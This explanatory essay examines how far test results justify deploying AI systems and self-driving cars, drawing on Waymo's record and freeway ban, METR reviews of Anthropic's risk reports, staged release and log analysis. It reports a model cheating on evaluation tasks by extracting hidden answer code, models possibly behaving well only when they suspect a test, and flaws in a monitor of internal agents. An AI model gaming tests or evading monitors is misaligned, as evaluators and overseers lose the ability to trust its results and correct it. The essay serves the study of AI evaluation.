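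These figures come from the company, though it publishes the data so that others can check them. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, they had 68% fewer crashes serious enough for a police report, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, their crash rate was higher than that of human drivers.

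Even so, Waymo doesn't claim a lower death rate, because its cars haven't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Cars that avoid nearly all serious injuries probably avoid most deaths too, but this inference from one kind of crash to another would be wrong if the cars had a rare fault that was usually fatal.

The comparison also covers only surface streets. Waymo left out freeways because its cars had driven only limited distances on them. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous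 vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Similar incidents had occurred in May.

Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It paused freeway service in other states too, while its cars kept driving on California's surface streets.

The safety record and the ban are compatible. A regulator who inferred from the 82% that Waymo's cars were safe on freeways would have had false reassurance, a belief in a system's safety based on too narrow a result. If, for illustration, 1% of the cars' miles had been on freeways, that would be 2.7 million miles, fewer than the 3.9 million failure-free miles in the table for matching the human injury rate. Only a small part of those miles would have been near roadworks. A car that drives into a closure without hitting anyone also doesn't add to the injury count, even if it nearly killed a construction worker.

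Waymo's cars had been driving on California's highways for years before the company offered the public freeway rides in November 2025, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Miles of ordinary freeway driving are evidence of how the cars handle ordinary conditions, and a developer could accumulate many of them while encountering few active closures.

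The record also provides almost no evidence about driving in snow, because none of the cities in it gets much. It pools miles from many versions of the software, and the latest version drove only some of them.

Waymo bases its claim that the cars are safe enough on a safety case made before it releases each version, not on this crash record. It uses the record afterwards to check whether its approval process works. It argues that good results in existing cities build confidence that the same process will produce good results in new areas. This argument is reasonable and can cover places where the cars have never driven. But it makes the freeway incidents more significant than they would be as isolated mistakes, because Waymo had also judged its cars ready for freeways.

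### When experience is enough

Direct evidence can make a wide inference unnecessary when a task is frequent and bounded and its failures are recoverable. Failures in a frequent task show up soon enough to be counted. In a bounded task, next month's cases will be much like last month's. If failures are recoverable, the organisation can learn from them without lasting harm.

Good test results can be enough to justify using a model to draft appointment letters. A clinic that checks 300 representative letters and finds no serious mistakes can be fairly confident that the rate of serious mistakes is below about 1%. Patients who get a wrong date can phone, and the clinic can correct the template. Test results can also be enough for legal research if lawyers know what to check for and check the work before they file it.

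The same 300 successes would be a poor reason to let a model set drug doses unsupervised, because a 1% rate of serious overdoses would be terrible. The clinic would want a much lower limit, perhaps one in a million, and confirming it would take about three million doses without a failure. If the true rate were one in 100,000, those doses would include about 30 serious overdoses. The clinic would discover the danger well before the three millionth dose, but only by harming patients.

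Driving is an intermediate case. A death is irreversible, but it can still make sense to gather evidence on public roads because one crash harms a limited number of people, human drivers already cause deaths at a known rate, and a regulator can withdraw permission quickly. California withdrew Waymo's permission only for freeways. Before the company's cars can return to them, Paoletto reports, Waymo has to show that they can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. More miles on city streets wouldn't do much to show that they can.

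Some harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon, could kill thousands of people at once, so a developer can't test for them by releasing a model gradually and counting the attacks. A year without an attack would also be weak evidence that novices can't use the model to make a pathogen, since such attacks are rare anyway and a capable attacker might need more than a year to prepare. The developer has to rely on indirect evidence, such as results on proxy tasks.

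## What makes the step from tests to deployment more reliable?

Developers often must rely on indirect evidence, but they can make their conclusions more reliable. The remedies address different weaknesses, so doing one well doesn't make up for leaving out another.

### Acting below the dangerous level

A safety margin is the gap between the capability level at which a developer acts and the level at which it expects serious harm. The margin has to allow for abilities the testers failed to draw out, progress between tests, and the time needed to build safeguards. In an essay for METR, Luca Righetti estimates that recent classifiers for dangerous biology took teams of engineers months to develop, and argues that companies should have them ready before a study shows an urgent need.

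Suppose evaluators measure a capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, and *T* is the length at which they expect serious harm. If users will manage tasks *e* times as long as the testers did, the length doubles every *d* months, and *m* months can pass before the next test is done and safeguards are working, the developer should act at

*T* / (*e* × 2^(*m*/*d*))

If *e* is 2, *d* is 3 and *m* is 6, that is 1/8 of the dangerous length. If progress were twice as fast, it would be 1/32.

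Progress may well have sped up that much at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's scores on a combined capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The index doesn't measure task length, so the figure can't be used directly in the formula, but a margin that was wide enough in 2025 may now be too narrow.

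A margin also requires tests that models still fail. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

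Some developers set an early-warning threshold below the dangerous level, but this helps only if people can tell when a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Even a very wide margin between the threshold and the dangerous level gives no protection if the test measures the wrong skill.

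### Checking benchmarks against trials

Righetti proposes running perhaps two large uplift trials a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies run on every model in between. If models with higher benchmark scores also helped novices more in the laboratory, developers would have direct evidence that the scores predict this help, which they now mostly assume.

Finding people who can run a trial well is a bigger obstacle than money. Righetti puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, which is between the estimates for two biology benchmarks, $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so Righetti considers it straightforward to add another model once the trial has its participants.

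However, adding models without adding people would make the results very noisy. If Active Site had split its 153 participants into five groups, each would have had about 31 people, and at the internet group's success rate only about two of them would have completed the core tasks. Researchers could get more data by comparing the models on a single step such as cell culture, but that wouldn't show how well benchmarks predict success at the whole workflow.

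The proposal also depends on being able to reverse a release. If a company runs a model on its own servers and a later trial finds more uplift than the benchmarks suggested, the company can tighten the safeguards. It will have run a higher risk for a few months, which Righetti thinks may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. A company that has published the weights can't take them back, so it would need the trial before release or a much wider margin. Righetti also excludes cases where the stakes between trials are intolerably high.

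Trials can influence what a company does. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says that concerning results in biology uplift trials are one reason the company has very strong biological safeguards.

### Testing the product people will use

For an ordinary product, a developer or customer can rely less on inference by testing the whole workflow. An airline that wants an AI agent for customer service might start with τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which the agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings and has to follow a written policy. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues examined 13 models on this benchmark in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026). Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had roughly the same score, but GPT-4 Turbo broke the policy about four times as often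 when simulated customers pressed for an exception.

That comparison uses only 13 questions, so the ratio is rough. But real customers will press for refunds, so an airline would learn more from trying both agents on its own policy with some stubborn customers than from the benchmark score. The result would apply only to that policy and the versions tested, and customers might later find arguments that nobody had tried. A similar test isn't possible for a biological weapon because nobody can run the workflow.

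### Releasing in stages

A staged release starts with a limited group of users and expands if nothing goes wrong. By the rule of three, *n* uses without a serious failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n*. If the next stage has *k* times as many uses, the expected number of failures in it could be as high as

*kn* × 3/*n* = 3*k*

A tenfold expansion could produce up to 30 failures, whether the first stage had a thousand uses or a million. Doubling the number of uses each time reduces that to six. Staged release therefore suits failures that a developer could tolerate in small numbers, but it is a poor safeguard against catastrophes.

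The calculation assumes that later users resemble earlier ones, although the first customers to get a new model may be unusually careful or closely vetted. It also assumes that the developer notices every failure. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

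Developers should also decide in advance what will trigger retesting. A new version is a sensible trigger, since a newer version of Mythos Preview with the same name completed The Last Ones twice as often as the first. A new tool or a much larger computing budget can change a model's performance just as much, and a serious incident is also a reason to retest. Without a written trigger, someone at the company has to argue for retesting a product that is already earning money. Developers still won't know to retest when users make changes without telling them.

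Tests tied to public release can come too late if a model is already dangerous during the developer's internal use. For misalignment risks, METR (2026) therefore considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessing each model at release.

### Reading the record instead of the score

An agent's log records its instructions, its actions, the results of those actions and the grading of its answer. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators need to analyse logs because a score can't show how the agent got it.

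A low score may reflect a faulty test. On τ-Bench Airline, Kirgis and colleagues found flaws in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had "correct" answers that conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. When the researchers left out the flawed tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent got right five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They interpret the increase as capability that the benchmark had hidden.

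That interpretation goes somewhat too far. The two averages imply that the agents passed only about 1.6% of the flawed tasks. Those tasks made up half the test, so removing them nearly doubles the average. The original score was clearly a poor measure, but nobody knows how the agents would have done if those tasks had been repaired.

Logs can also expose inflated scores. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found the measurement of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

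Finding a shortcut takes skill, and some people would therefore count it as a success. But evaluators want to predict performance elsewhere, and a customer's problem won't come with a hidden file that contains the answer. Others would fix the benchmarks instead. Kirgis and colleagues agree that evaluators should fix them, but doubt that evaluators can foresee every shortcut an agent will find.

The logs are too long for people to read in full, so evaluators use other AI models to read them. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for a specific behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task. That seems right for narrow questions, but models have done worse on open-ended ones. METR and Redwood Research reviewed roughly 1,300 very long transcripts from the July attack on Hugging Face. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that the GPT-5.6 Sol agents that helped with the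 analysis repeatedly omitted evidence, made errors and were overconfident.

Even a perfect AI reader can find incidents only in the logs it receives. While assembling material to share with METR, Anthropic discovered the transcripts that its July search had missed. In the wider search that followed, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking an AI reader's labels against human judgments on logs that weren't used to refine its instructions. To avoid missing rare, dangerous actions, they would accept more false alarms.

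### Right conclusion, weak argument

METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 show what can go wrong when a company combines its evidence into an argument. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

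METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, judges this survey evidence inadequate. The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Employees were also told in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the capability in or out, and one table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see".

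Five of the 16 employees initially gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of them had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on them, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. But following up only on the worrying answers leaves any reassuring answers based on a misunderstanding uncorrected.

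METR raised a further objection that a better survey wouldn't have fixed. Ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger, because AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers completely. For example, it could run all the experiments while people chose the direction.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research.

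The survey didn't support the conclusion, because its results would probably have been much the same if the conclusion had been wrong. If everyone at Anthropic had believed there was a 40% chance that the model met the threshold, all 16 respondents could have chosen the reassuring answer. The conclusion could still be right, and METR's other evidence for it was better. A model able to automate research would probably have done better on METR's tests, and somebody would probably have noticed it automating research in public use.

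The distinction matters when Anthropic tests its next model. It will have to decide whether to release that model without months of public use to draw on, and METR's results for Opus 4.6 don't apply to a stronger system. Anthropic could easily repeat the survey, and might trust it more because its conclusion was correct last time. But the same questions could produce the same reassuring answers even if the new model were dangerous.

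METR's review of the August report raises a similar worry about misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report.

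Anthropic cites four kinds of evidence for its claim that unknown severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. It says two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion if they are reasonably independent. But if models behave well whenever they suspect a test, both the alignment tests and the experience with earlier models could mislead in the same way. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its report, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

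Even the claim that capabilities were limited depended partly on judgment, because the August report covers Mythos 5, and in June METR had been unable to set an upper limit on that model's abilities. A more capable successor would need the evidence about alignment and safeguards that METR found lacking.

### How much to rely on judgment

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the industry can't develop safety standards if outsiders have to rely on opaque judgment. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify, so outside investigators should focus on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence means.

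Publication would let companies learn from each other. Competitors find it hard to share details privately, for social and legal reasons, and the papers they already publish often leave out practical information needed to copy a method. Publication would also let independent scientists, who gain much less from fast development than company employees do, help set the standards. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

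Some of the best evidence is dangerous or commercially valuable, which is a reason to keep it confidential. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help an attacker, and an account of how a company speeds up its research could help its rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If rapid AI development is itself dangerous, this is a safety reason as well as a commercial one.

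Publication would not remove the need for judgment either. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to combine it. Publishing all of it would have let more people try, but there was no agreed method for turning it into an estimate of risk.

Cotra accepts that investigators must allow for redactions and limited time. In METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, she and her colleagues described their methods but didn't share the prompts they gave their AI analysts. She still seems to be right about standards, because a rule that every company must follow can't depend on evidence that only one company and its reviewer have seen. A single release decision may have to rely on confidential evidence, in which case it matters a great deal who judges it.

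*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic, and no authority that the company can't revoke. The October assessment gives this criticism some support. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on it for eleven weeks. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

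The public knows about these problems because METR disclosed them. METR also took no payment from Anthropic and published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Disclosure lets readers discount METR's conclusions where they see fit, though it doesn't give METR any power over the company. Evaluators could also publish predictions before each study, as Righetti recommends for trials. Over time, outsiders could then check how good the evaluators' judgment is, even without seeing the confidential evidence.

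### Harms too rare to test for

None of these remedies addresses the risk of a rare catastrophe. A margin works only if there is a warning sign to measure, staged release works only if people can survive the failures, and a log records only what has already happened. A developer who wants to go ahead anyway needs some reason other than testing to think that the catastrophe won't happen.

Developers can argue from the design of the whole system, as engineers do for nuclear plants. Suppose two separate barriers each fail less than once in 1,000 attempts, which a developer can show with about 3,000 failure-free trials of each. If they fail independently, both will fail together less than once in a million attempts. Showing this by testing the whole system would take about three million failure-free trials.

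The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the two barriers fail independently. If some trick defeats both barriers once in 10,000 attempts, the combined failure rate is at least 100 times the calculated limit. Testing one barrier 3,000 times would have a 74% chance of missing the trick. A model and an AI monitor trained on similar data might well share a weakness like this. The developer would need to build the barriers differently and explain why the same attack shouldn't work on both.

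Another option is to limit how many tasks the model does. If a model causes a disaster once in ten million tasks, a billion tasks would cause about 100 disasters, while a million tasks would have about a 10% chance of causing one. That is still a high risk, and it means giving up 99.9% of the use. It is often better to restrict particular actions, for example by keeping the model away from systems where a mistake can't be undone. Limits like these don't work for a model whose weights are public, because users can ignore them.

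They also have to apply before release, because the Hugging Face attack happened during testing. OpenAI said on 18 August that it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

Delay gives a developer time to build better barriers, but another month of the same tests would provide almost no evidence about a one-in-a-billion failure. A delay can also be hard for one company to sustain if its competitors carry on. Cotra wants companies to keep slowing down when their safety work requires it, but thinks that lasting safety will probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally. Until such standards exist, a company that pauses has to choose its own condition for resuming. It would do well to publish that condition at the start, before pressure to resume makes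 a weaker one look acceptable.
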